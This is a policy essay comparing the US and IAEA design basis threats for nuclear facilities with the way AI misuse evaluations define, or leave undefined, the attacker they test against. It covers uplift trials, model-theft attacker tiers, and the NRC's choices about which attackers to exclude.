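# Design basis threats and attacker capability tiers in AI misuse evaluation

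## What is a design basis threat, and why compare it with AI misuse testing?

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to withstand. Engineers design nuclear plants to survive hurricanes and earthquakes of a specified strength, and a DBT similarly specifies the attacker they should plan for. The glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's civilian nuclear facilities, defines the term as a description of "the type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" against whom a security system has to protect. *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes non-binding security guidance for governments, gives nearly the same definition and adds that the attacker may be an outsider or an insider, meaning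 someone with authorised access to the site, its activities or its sensitive information.

In the United States, the NRC writes the DBTs. It also licenses the companies that run nuclear facilities, known as licensees, inspects their sites and enforces the rules. Other countries divide the work differently, but the IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, sets out a common order of steps. Police, intelligence services and other agencies first pool what they know about possible attackers and past attacks to produce a threat assessment, which covers the credible threats they can identify. One authority then derives the DBT from that assessment. Operators, who have to pay for the guards, may tell the authority what defending against a stronger attacker would cost. The IAEA recommends taking this into account,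 but the authority makes the final decision.

The NRC keeps two DBTs, one for each harm it wants to prevent. The first covers radiological sabotage, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) defines as a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through radiation. The second covers theft or diversion of strategic special nuclear material, which, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, is material usable in a nuclear device or weapon. When the NRC revised its DBT rule in 2007, it applied the sabotage DBT to power reactors and to Category I fuel cycle facilities, which handle weapon-usable material, and the theft DBT to the Category I facilities alone. It is practical to keep the two separate because a thief has to get out with the material, while a saboteur only has to get in, so a defence that relies on catching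 people as they leave may not stop a saboteur.

### Making "secure enough" testable

The NRC describes the purpose of its threat work as determining "how much physical protection is enough". The answer depends on the attacker as well as the fences and guards, and the DBT describes that attacker. Under what the IAEA calls performance-based regulation, the regulator gives the DBT to the operator, and together they work out attack scenarios that such an attacker could credibly carry out at that site. The operator then designs protection that defeats those scenarios and describes it in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates before approving it.

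In the United States, the NRC lets each licensee develop its own defensive strategy for its site, then reviews and approves the plans. It also oversees force-on-force exercises, in which a team playing the DBT attacker mounts a mock attack. The DBT describes characteristics of the attackers, such as their number, training and weapons, but not a plan of attack, so one description can serve sites with quite different layouts.

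Another way to regulate is the prescriptive approach, in which the regulator lists the measures it wants and the operator installs them, perhaps without learning which attacker the regulator had in mind. An inspector can check such a list quickly, but has no reason to find out whether a fence of the required height would stop an attacker. The IAEA accepts both approaches. It suggests DBTs mainly for facilities where an attack would have severe consequences, because a DBT requires more money and competence from both the regulator and the operator.

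The United States may soon rely more on the performance-based approach. In a June 2026 press release, the NRC announced a proposal to replace several prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones (NRC, 2026). The proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026), describes the existing physical protection regulations as structured around the two DBTs. If the change goes through, licensees will have fewer fixed requirements to meet, and whether their security is adequate will presumably depend more on the description of the attacker.

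Whether a facility is "secure enough" depends on which attacker it must defend against and how reliably it must succeed. Even a complete DBT specifies only the attacker. The NRC requires licensees to defend against the DBT "with high assurance", which is demanding but vague.

The DBT also does not cover every attacker that the threat assessment identifies. A beyond-DBT threat is an attacker stronger than the one in the DBT, and the operator is not required to plan a full defence against it. The IAEA gives the state the main responsibility for such attackers, although the operator may still have to help. Outsiders cannot check exactly where the NRC has set the limit of the DBT, because the public rule gives only the attacker's general traits. The Congressional Research Service explains that the NRC keeps specifics, such as weapons and ammunition, in classified adversary characteristics documents.

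### The same gap in AI testing

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone deliberately cause serious harm. Such harms include chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, according to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft voluntary guidelines for developers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main evaluation methods. Evaluators can run the model through automated questions and tasks, ask experts to probe it as an attacker might (red-teaming), or measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other available tools.

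An uplift trial works much like a medical trial. One group gets the model, a control group does not, and the difference between their results is the estimate of uplift. Zhang gives an example from March 2026, when Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley tested novices on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Participants with access to several leading models were about four times more accurate than those with only ordinary internet search.

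Developers use such results to decide how much protection a model needs. Many of them have published capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they say stronger protections become necessary. To make a threshold usable, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, ties it to a measurable score on a set of test tasks. The protections include model safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions two common ones, monitoring and training the model to refuse. (In the nuclear field "safeguards" usually means accounting for nuclear material, which is unrelated.)

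Suppose a plant manager says the plant is secure. Its fence and two night guards would stop a curious trespasser but not a trained, armed team. An inspector can't check the manager's claim until the manager specifies which kind of intruder it covers.

"The model is safe" has the same defect. A model might explain textbook biology clearly but make mistakes on questions that only a specialist would think to ask. A beginner could learn a lot from it, while a specialist would learn nothing and might be misled. A developer who reported "no meaningful uplift" would be right only about the specialist. Similarly, the fourfold difference in the March 2026 trial applies to novices whose alternative was a search engine, and we can infer little from it about how much a trained virologist would gain.

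The U.S. AI Safety Institute says misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", since they depend partly on the motives, resources and constraints of the people misusing it. Its draft therefore recommends that developers write threat profiles before training a model. A profile describes the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks where the model would matter, and the harm itself. Developers may need several profiles for one ability because, for example, a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

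Zhang argues that, in practice, risk work before a model's release routinely leaves the attacker implicit or describes the attacker inconsistently. The main reason to look at the nuclear case is that nuclear regulators faced the same problem decades ago, and the DBTs have been in the NRC's regulations since 1979.

A developer hardly needs to name an attacker if its model fails every dangerous task under every reasonable test, because such a model helps nobody. Developers have relied on this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the typical use of these evaluations as showing that a model lacks the abilities misuse would require. But the argument only works for weak models. In February 2026, as Zhang reports, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction,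 a statement that already specifies a kind of attacker. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer's case rests on its model safeguards, and whether those hold depends on who is trying to get around them and for how long.

### Attacking a facility, using a model, stealing a model

The comparison has a major limitation. A DBT describes someone attacking a facility, while a misuse evaluation concerns someone using a model to attack something else. A nuclear saboteur targets the plant and has to get past its guards. Someone misusing a model may have an ordinary account and no quarrel with the developer, and the intended victims and most of the obstacles are elsewhere. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, that the model helps with only some of them, and that the rest may require physical infrastructure or controlled materials. A mock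 attack on a plant shows whether the attackers reach their target, but a misuse evaluation usually covers only a few of the tasks, and the evaluator has to infer the rest.

The difference also affects which attackers to plan for. A guard force that can hold off a large, well-trained team can usually hold off a small, clumsy one, so a regulator can set the DBT near the top of the range it wants covered and expect that to cover most weaker attackers. (Insiders complicate this because their advantage is access more than strength.) But a well-funded weapons programme with its own scientists may get little uplift from a model that would greatly increase what an amateur could do. Testing only against the strongest attackers could therefore miss the people the model helps most.

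Some misuse looks more like an attack on the developer. A user who words a request to trick a model out of refusing is working against a defence the developer built. Even so, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this unauthorised use, because the user was entitled to access and abused it. The closest nuclear equivalent is the insider, who also starts with legitimate access. But a plant's insiders are a limited group whom the licensee can screen, while a popular model may have many millions of users about whom the developer knows very little.

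Stealing a model is a third case, and it is much closer to the nuclear one. The attacker wants the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and has to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider to get them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute classes this as unauthorised access and treats protection against it as a separate objective. It particularly resembles the theft DBT, because in both cases an outsider or an insider tries to take something dangerous from a company for use elsewhere. For model theft, AI security also already has something like a ranked list of attackers. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation, have defined five attacker tiers, ranked by such things as skill, money and time, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions.

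Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so theft is no longer a concern. But misuse is harder to stop. Zhang notes that people who download such a model can disable outside monitoring and train away its refusals, and that the developer cannot recall it.

When a model stays on the developer's servers, theft and misuse both matter, but different people are likely to attempt each. According to Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety policy, which Zhang quotes, the low- to medium-resourced actors likely to gain the most uplift toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's third tier (cybercrime syndicates and insiders). If that is right, a developer who uses a single description of "the attacker" for both theft and misuse will probably get one of them wrong.

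## What does a published design basis threat say about the attacker?

The public description of the attacker that American nuclear facilities must defend against is a few hundred words long and makes up most of paragraph (a) of *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The version in force in July 2026 gives the attacker the same features as the version the NRC adopted in 2007. It has one list for radiological sabotage and another for theft. Both lists start with a violent assault from outside, followed by an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land, a vehicle bomb on water and a cyber attack.

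### Attribute by attribute

The outside assault can involve open violence, stealth or deception, including diversions. Licensees must assume that the attackers could organise in any of four ways: one group using one entry point, several groups using several, a mixture of groups and individuals, or individuals who each use a separate entry point. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the final text of the rule, makes clear that a plan able to defeat only one of these arrangements would not comply.

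The NRC first proposed "one or more teams". Commenters objected that "or" might let a licensee plan only for the easier case. They cited a 2005 decision in which the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's own panel for licensing disputes, had found this kind of phrase ambiguous. The NRC did not concede the point, but it rewrote the phrase. The longer version matters because several groups are not always more dangerous than one. The NRC points out that some sites' defences are weaker against a concentrated force and others against attackers arriving from several directions, so no single formation would test every site.

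The attackers are well trained, with military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". A licensee can't count on them to turn back under fire. They also know enough about the site to identify the equipment or locations needed for a successful attack, so the site needs guarding even if its layout is kept secret. The NRC notes that they might have got this knowledge from an insider.

The design basis threat lists inside help as a separate attribute of the attacker. This help can be passive, such as supplying information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining the fight, and the licensee has to plan for both. The list also has a separate entry for an "internal threat". *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, explains this as a threat from inside without any external activity.

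The NRC defines "insider" narrowly. One commenter wanted the term to include emergency responders and National Guard troops, some of whom were then stationed at plants. The NRC refused because these people do not work for the licensee, fall outside the NRC's authority and have no unescorted access to the protected area. If an attacker infiltrated a police unit that responded to an emergency, the NRC would classify that person as an external attacker, but the licensee would still have to plan for the deception.

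The rule describes the attackers' equipment only by class, without quantities. They carry "suitable weapons", including hand-held automatic weapons, and equipment that includes explosives and incapacitating agents. They may use land or water vehicles to transport people and equipment or as bombs, and a vehicle bomb may be coordinated with an assault. The rule omits aircraft because the NRC regards active defence against them as the military's job.

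The last item is "a cyber attack". In its 2007 notice, the NRC explained that this meant the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and code, lock people out, or stop the computers and the equipment they control. This covers only what the attack does, so under the public text the attacker could be a teenager or an intelligence service. The text is more specific about the physical assault, whose attackers it describes as trained, committed and well informed.

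### A composite attacker

The NRC calls the DBT a "composite set of adversary features" against which private guards should reasonably have to defend. The features may come from different groups. No known group matches the full list, and the NRC did not intend one to. To compile it, NRC staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies then comment on the result.

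The NRC also says that the rule does not focus on attackers' identity, sponsors or nationality. When commenters asked how an organisation like al-Qaeda fitted in, the agency answered that a force is within the DBT or beyond it according to its capabilities. This is sensible for a document that has to last, because groups split, rename themselves and disappear, but a fence that delays a trained team will delay it whoever sent it. Engineers also learn almost nothing from a label like "terrorist" or "criminal group" until someone adds the number of people, their skills and their equipment. An AI developer's threat profile has the same weakness if it describes the attacker only as a "criminal group".

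A composite attacker can combine traits that no real group has together. Suppose one group in the threat assessment is rich and heavily armed but wants to survive, while another is poor and badly equipped but ready to die. If the regulator takes the most dangerous traits from each, it gets a rich, heavily armed group that is ready to die. Operators would then have to pay for defences against a group that may not exist.

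The IAEA's guide warns against building a design basis threat (DBT) from the most extreme traits, and asks authorities instead for a "credible combination that could realistically occur together". The NRC likewise denies that its DBTs represent a worst case. However, outsiders can't check whether the NRC's composite is credible, because that depends largely on quantities they can't see. For example, whether an attacking force could plausibly combine military training, inside help and a vehicle bomb may depend on its size.

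### Why "small group" disappeared

Before 2007, the sabotage DBT described an attack by "several persons" and the theft DBT described one by "a small group". The NRC replaced both phrases with the four formations because it considered the old wording highly subjective and of little help in making the rule clearer.

The complaint about the drafting is fair, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a dozen people are a small group. But the new text gives the public no indication of how many attackers to expect, although it is precise about how they might divide up. The old phrases gave at least a vague idea of the number, because "small group" ruled out a force of hundreds.

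The NRC acknowledged part of this, writing that removing the phrases "increased the potential flexibility of the design basis adversary". Other edits in the same revision had a similar effect. Weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons became weapons "including" them, which made these weapons an example rather than an upper limit. The inside helper had been "a knowledgeable individual", and the NRC removed the singular to allow more than one. The public text now allows a stronger attacker and gives a much weaker indication of the limits on the attacker's strength, which moved into documents that the public cannot read.

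### The public rule and the restricted documents

Those documents are regulatory guides, which explain how to comply with the rule, and adversary characteristics documents, which fill in the details it omits. The NRC derives those details largely from intelligence. The guide for the sabotage DBT contains Safeguards Information, a legal label for sensitive security information. The term is unrelated to material accounting or AI model safeguards. The guide for the theft DBT is classified. Only people with both clearance and a need to know may read either guide.

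Only the public rule legally binds licensees. The NRC says that the guides and the adversary characteristics documents are guidance and that it cannot enforce them as regulations. It can therefore revise them without inviting public comment, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the rule's text.

Several commenters called this secret rulemaking. The nuclear industry was also unhappy, because it wanted the NRC to incorporate the restricted documents into the rule by reference, so that licensees would have a formal say when the details changed. The NRC declined, partly because incorporation might have exposed the documents to public disclosure. It did share drafts with licensees, at the request of the industry's trade association, and with New Jersey and Illinois, which had obtained clearance.

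The NRC's main defence was that people could comment without seeing the restricted documents. Members of the public did submit views on how many attackers and how much explosive licensees should have to face, but they could not know whether they were asking for more or less than the NRC already required. The claim that the public text contains every legal requirement is also hard to reconcile with how licensees use it. The rule's wording could equally describe a handful of attackers or a force many times that size, and a plant manager has to know which it is before deciding how many guards to hire. Industry commenters made the same complaint, writing that the details drive the design of protective measures.

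Still, some secrecy is hard to avoid. An attacker who knew exactly what the guards had prepared for would know how much more to bring, and the IAEA advises governments to protect any DBT used to design security as sensitive information. The disagreement is over how tightly the public text should constrain the secret one. Under the 2007 rule, the public text constrains the kinds of attack fairly well but hardly limits their scale.

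### Sabotage and theft compared

The rule's lists for sabotage and theft are almost identical. The only difference in the attacker's features is that the sabotage list describes vehicles carrying people and equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", a phrase the theft list lacks. The NRC says the legal requirements are the same and the differences are in the guides and the adversary characteristics documents, which it will not discuss. The public therefore cannot tell whether the NRC expects thieves to be stronger than saboteurs, weaker, or just differently equipped.

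The rule is more informative about what the thieves are after. The theft DBT covers "formula quantities" of strategic special nuclear material, and Varnado gives the formula:

grams = (grams of contained uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A facility holds Category I material if it has at least 5,000 weighted grams, with each gram of plutonium counting as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. Two kilograms of plutonium therefore reaches the threshold.

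The formula measures only the quantity of material, and the NRC has not always treated quantity as decisive. In 2005 it allowed Duke Energy to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at the Catawba plant. The assemblies met the formula, so the theft DBT would normally have applied. But each was more than 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and was less than six per cent plutonium by weight. The NRC concluded that thieves would not find them attractive and exempted the company from several theft-protection requirements.

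### How the IAEA builds a threat description

The NRC publishes a design basis threat but little of the method used to develop it. The IAEA's 2021 guide gives governments a step-by-step method for developing one but does not supply the results.

The threat assessment comes before the design basis threat, and the IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each threat. They include obvious ones, such as weapons, explosives and the number of attackers, and some that are easier to forget, such as sources of funding, persistence, influence over staff and local sympathisers.

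The responsible authority then screens the assessment, dropping attackers who lack the ability or the will to cause unacceptable radiological consequences. It should not drop an attacker because a site's existing security would defeat it. Otherwise the DBT would no longer include the attacker that justified the security, and an operator could remove the measures that had made the attacker seem harmless. The authority should also hesitate to drop a highly capable attacker just because it seems to have no motive, since evidence about motives may be poor. It should record the reasons for its decisions and reconsider those decisions if new information undermines the reasons.

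Next, the authority sorts the remaining attackers into types and gives each type a credible set of traits. It adjusts these traits for policy reasons, such as cost or caution, and then tailors them to the facility. Finally, it consults other agencies and affected parties and finalizes the text.

The NRC differs from the IAEA on tailoring. A commenter argued in the 2007 proceedings that every plant should have its own DBT, because locations and surrounding populations differ. The NRC replied that comparable facilities should face the same DBT and that each licensee's security plan can address local conditions. A uniform DBT holds these facilities' defences to the same standard, but a threat specific to one region must then be included in every facility's DBT or left out of all of them.

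The IAEA guide ends with a model DBT, an empty table with one column for an armed attacker and one for an unarmed one. The authority fills in the number of people, their funding, their tactics and so on. The table has no row for motive, although the threat assessment starts with it, presumably because motive has already been used to decide who stays on the list. It does have a row for willingness to die, since that affects what the guards must be able to do.

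The model is much more detailed than the NRC's public rule on cyber attacks. It has separate rows for software tools, hardware tools, expertise, persistence, the ability to tamper with the supply chain, and help from an insider. An authority that filled in these rows would describe a particular level of cyber attacker. The NRC may have done this in its restricted documents, but its public rule contains only the phrase "a cyber attack".

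### Matching the description to the consequences

Developing a full design basis threat for every hospital with a radioactive source would be excessive, so the IAEA offers a simpler alternative, the representative threat statement. The authority develops it in much the same way, but with less rigour, usually with fewer organisations, and without tailoring it to a site. It suits prescriptive regulation because the regulator can keep the statement to itself, work out the attack scenarios, and turn them into a list of required measures.

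The IAEA recommends considering a DBT for severe cases, including theft of the most sensitive category of nuclear material and sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. For lesser consequences, a representative threat statement is often enough, but a government should still consider a DBT if it knows of someone who intends to attack, if it knows of a highly capable group whose intentions are unclear, or if its information is too poor to judge.

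The United States also grades its requirements, though less tidily. The DBTs in § 73.1 apply only where another section of the regulations refers to them, so a facility can escape them simply because the section that governs it never mentions them. The NRC described the coverage in 2007 as follows:

| Facility | Sabotage DBT | Theft DBT |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Yes | No |
| Category I fuel cycle facilities | Yes | Yes |
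| Spent fuel storage, general licence | Yes, with exceptions such as the waterborne bomb | No |
| Spent fuel storage, specific licence | No | No |
| Research and test reactors | No | No |

The rule also exempts some other licensees from the vehicle-related parts of the sabotage DBT and from the vehicle bomb provisions in both DBTs.

Some of these gradations follow from the danger. Spent fuel is large, hot and so radioactive that the NRC considers most of it "self-protecting" against theft, so a power reactor has to be protected only against sabotage. Others are harder to explain. A commenter pointed out that sites with the two types of storage licence may keep nearly identical fuel in identical casks. The NRC agreed that the rules differed, but said that a 2002 order had given both types equivalent protection in practice. It was considering new rules to make the requirements consistent.

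Nearly two decades later, the NRC still hasn't settled the matter. In February 2026 it abandoned three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a future underground repository, citing, among other reasons, a change of priorities after an executive order from President Trump, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). Four months later, it proposed a wider revision of its security requirements that would make the two licences more consistent and let storage sites outside a reactor's protected area adopt security programmes that fit their own level of risk.

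Research reactors were the most contested exemption. Two commenters argued that any reactor holding a Category I quantity of highly enriched uranium should protect it from theft as strictly as any other Category I facility. The NRC disagreed, saying that most research reactors have little nuclear material, in forms that are difficult to disperse or handle, and that those still using highly enriched uranium were going to convert to a less enriched fuel or intended to. This answer is good on sabotage but weaker on theft, because the commenters had asked about the reactors that did hold a Category I quantity. Conversion would remove the problem, but not until it was complete.

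The June 2026 proposal would change some of these distinctions. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, sharply criticizes it in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). UCS welcomes one part, which would tighten protection against the theft of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel that many experimental small reactors need and that the NRC had previously treated as less dangerous. But UCS says the proposal would no longer require guards to prevent some acts of sabotage that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC maintains that security would remain adequate. If UCS has read the proposal correctly, a regulator can relax protection considerably by reducing the range of consequences that guards must prevent,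 without changing its description of the attacker.

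## How do regulators decide which attackers to leave out?

In its 2007 notice, the NRC describes the attacker in its DBTs as the largest one against which private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend". The NRC could therefore leave out a real, hostile group strong enough to wreck a reactor because it would be too much for a private guard force.

Limiting the DBT to attackers that a guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat makes some sense. A licensee can't obey a rule that demands the impossible, and few people want power companies to own anti-aircraft missiles. But the test is hard to apply on its own, because what a guard force can defeat depends on its size, and the NRC has a large say in that. If the NRC told every plant to hire twice as many guards, it could reasonably expect them to defeat a larger attacking force, and the DBT could rise to match. Something else has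 to set the limit. The NRC points to an old exclusion for enemies of the state, legal restrictions on guards' weapons, and the government's share of the defense, and it denies that cost sets the limit.

### Enemies of the state

The exclusion, 10 CFR 50.13, dates from 1967 and is older than any DBT. It exempts licensees from protecting against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The worry at the time was that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, declined to make companies prepare for missiles, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The majority opinion in a later case about the DBT, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), quotes the reasoning the earlier court accepted, which was that reactor designers could not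 practicably protect against "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons" and that the nation's defences had to deal with the risk of enemy attack because the whole nation shared it.

It is unclear whether identity or capability makes an attacker an enemy. If it is identity, a soldier sent by a hostile government is an enemy even if he carries only a rifle, and the words "other person" might include al-Qaeda. If it is capability, the exclusion covers missiles and bombers, whoever sends them.

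The nuclear industry has argued for a broad reading of the "enemy of the state" exclusion. When the NRC added vehicle bombs to the DBT in 1994, the industry said that the exclusion already covered such attacks. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier is far more practical than defending against a missile. After the NRC proposed a new version of the rule in November 2005, industry commenters argued that any further increase in the DBT would conflict with the exclusion. The NRC disagreed again in its 2007 notice, saying that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the state" are different concepts and that the DBT could grow if guards became more capable.

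The NRC reads the exclusion mainly in terms of capability and practicality. This is probably the better reading, but it makes the exclusion much less useful as a limit. If regulators use practicality to decide which attacks fall under 50.13, they cannot also use 50.13 to decide what is practical. The rule plainly excludes missiles, but it doesn't help regulators choose between a fairly large ground force and a very large one.

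Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners who voted on the 2007 rule, made a similar complaint. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007), he wrote that the agency had not adequately defined "enemy of the state" and proposed a separate rulemaking to do so. He also suggested that the limit on what the NRC can ask of guards is the point where the government would have to promote private paramilitary forces, rather than a financial one. The other four commissioners approved the rule, which left the phrase undefined.

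### Guards' weapons and the government's share

Guards at nuclear sites can generally use only the weapons available to civilians. A 2005 law allowed the NRC to authorise more sophisticated ones, but the most powerful remain reserved for the military and law enforcement. The NRC concludes that it would be unreasonable for a DBT to include attackers whom guards could defeat only with those reserved weapons.

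The NRC's strongest argument for leaving out some attackers is that the law restricts which weapons guards can carry. A licensee cannot get around that limit by spending more, and outsiders can understand it. But the law restricts the type of weapon and not the number of guards carrying it, so it does not help the NRC decide how many guards to require. If the attackers have rifles, more guards with rifles, in better positions, can defeat more of them.

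The NRC also relies on other agencies. It calls the defence of critical infrastructure a shared responsibility and says it has to make some assumptions about what the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the police will do. When several commenters asked it to state where the licensee's duty ends and the government's begins, the NRC answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable" and that it would rather help everyone coordinate their plans. It expects guards who meet an attacker beyond the DBT to keep fighting, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness".

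Commissioner Edward McGaffigan was more optimistic. He thought even an attacking force well beyond the DBT would fail, because licensees employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, who would fight from protected positions behind several layers of barriers. He may have been right, but the NRC requires high assurance only against the DBT, so a licensee does not have to demonstrate that it could defeat a stronger force.

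The NRC is also limited because it can set the licensee's share of the work but not the government's. It acknowledges that it cannot demand that the government deploy military forces. Some commenters concluded that the federal government should take over plant security if private guards can't cope with certain attackers. The NRC replied that it had no authority to arrange this, that two separate groups of employees would confuse the chain of command in an emergency, and that a federal force might cost the government more than $1 billion a year.

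These are decent reasons for keeping private guards, but they don't show that anyone else is ready for the attackers those guards don't have to defeat. Jaczko wanted to fill that gap with teams of federal, state and local police who would train together at nuclear sites and could help to defend a plant or retake it. He modelled the idea on the urban search-and-rescue teams that the government sends to collapsed buildings. Under his proposal, someone else would at least be responsible for every attacker that the NRC took off the licensee's list.

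### How many attackers?

The NRC keeps the number of attackers in the DBT secret but has published an outline of how it chose that number. Its staff looked at the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years and compared the results with earlier analyses to find long-term trends. They kept the rare, very large attacks in the data. They also studied the few known attacks on protected facilities, along with terrorists' manuals on armed assault. Law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part.

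The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the April 2003 revision of the DBT, on which the NRC based much of the 2007 rule. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that the NRC's staff considered a larger number of attackers but decided against it because a larger group would be more likely to be detected before it could attack in the United States.

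For weapons and other characteristics, the staff used a screening procedure they had begun developing in 1999. They first dropped anything more typical of a foreign military than of terrorists. For the rest, they considered which groups had used each one, how often and where, how easily others could get it, and how well guarded the targets had been. The staff gave less weight to a weapon that had appeared only in a civil war abroad than to one that terrorists had used in a stable country, because the NRC assumes that attackers in the United States would find it harder to organise and stay hidden.

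The screening is sensible, but regulators cannot derive a cut-off from it or from the statistics. Even if the data showed that nine in ten attacks involved no more than a certain number of people, regulators would still have to decide whether covering nine in ten was enough. The NRC has not published what share of attacks it aimed to cover.

Another problem with the sample is that attackers can choose the size of their group to suit the target, so a raid on an unguarded building is weak evidence of how many people would attack a guarded plant. The NRC addressed this well by studying attacks on protected facilities separately, but there were few of them. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict the NRC's number. They also stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was and how little intelligence existed about threats to nuclear plants.

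Regulators can't easily choose a DBT by likelihood, as engineers do when they design for a once-in-a-century storm. Engineers may have long weather records, and storms don't respond to defenses. A terrorist group may well bring more people if it learns that a plant has hired more guards, or it may pick another plant.

The hijackings of 11 September 2001 could be counted as one attack or four. Several commenters wanted the DBT to include about as many attackers as the 19 hijackers. The NRC replied that the government's official terrorism report for 2001 had described "four separate but coordinated aircraft hijackings", while the FBI had counted a single act of terrorism by four coordinated teams. The NRC said it had considered both views but did not say which it adopted. According to GAO, NRC staff concluded that several cells like those of 11 September would not necessarily all attack the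 same plant.

Both counts are defensible for different purposes. Counting four teams makes sense for estimating how many people are likely to arrive at one target, although two of the teams struck the same complex, the World Trade Center. The total of 19 is the relevant number for estimating how many people a terrorist organisation can coordinate inside the United States without the police stopping them. It is also some evidence against the staff's argument that detection would prevent a larger attack.

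McGaffigan objected to the comparison, writing that the hijackers were "pilots and thugs armed with box cutters" with no sign of paramilitary training. He argued that a competent force of that size would have to train together, which would make it easier to detect. His point about training was reasonable. But the DBT already assumes attackers with military skills who have escaped detection, and GAO reports that the commissioners accepted that a plant might get no specific warning of an attack. It is unclear why the chance of detection should limit the number of attackers the NRC plans for but not their training.

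### Does cost set the limit?

The NRC has a legal reason to deny that cost shapes the DBTs. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. It may consider cost only when it adds safety measures beyond that level. In its 2007 notice, the NRC accordingly states that the DBTs "are not defined by cost considerations".

Under the same notice, the NRC may still weigh the relative costs of different ways of implementing the requirements when it decides how licensees should comply. The adversary characteristics documents and the regulatory guides describe how to comply. Those documents are restricted, so outsiders cannot check how far cost has affected them.

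GAO's auditors compared successive drafts of the 2003 design basis threat, read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had cast them. They judged the process "generally logical and well defined", but also found several decisions that are hard to explain by intelligence alone.

In January 2003 the NRC's staff sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. They asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and what it would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size NEI had proposed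 and removed some of the weapons. They kept the violent insider, even though NEI had estimated that the extra personnel would cost $5 million per site per year.

NRC officials told GAO that they had made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence and what was reasonable, not because the industry had objected. This may be true. The staff said they reduced the size of the vehicle bomb because terrorists had rarely used such large ones, which could be correct even if the industry pointed it out. However, GAO noted that the staff made changes recommended by the industry "even though the intelligence information had not changed". GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence and raised the possibility of actual influence, but it did not find that the industry had distorted the analysis.

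The NRC replied that it had consulted the industry while still analysing intelligence because it wanted to move quickly after the 2001 attacks. It had since gone back to finishing its proposals before asking for comments. GAO thought this was not enough and recommended that a different office collect the industry's views. GAO later recorded that the NRC had assigned another branch to do the initial evaluation of industry feedback, and that the threat analysts would give senior management their own assessment before seeking any feedback.

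This change protects the analysts, but the commissioners make the final decision. In 2003 they removed two more weapons that the staff had wanted to keep, although GAO considered the intelligence for including them strong. They gave no reason in the memorandum recording the decision. In their individual comments, one commissioner said the weapons were representative of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the threat had grown but wanted the staff to study whether guards could reasonably defend against it. A third would have included both weapons, and told GAO that one reason for including one of them was that defending against it seemed affordable.

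The commissioners meant different things by "reasonable" when they applied it to a real case. At least one considered cost. In that case, cost was an argument for a stronger DBT because the defence against the weapon was affordable, but regulators could use the same test to leave out a weapon that is too expensive to defend against.

The Department of Energy also writes a DBT for its own nuclear sites. GAO found that the department had used intelligence similar to the NRC's. Yet for radiological sabotage at comparable facilities, the department's DBT included weapons that the NRC had left out. Since both agencies started from much the same evidence, their different limits must reflect different policy choices.

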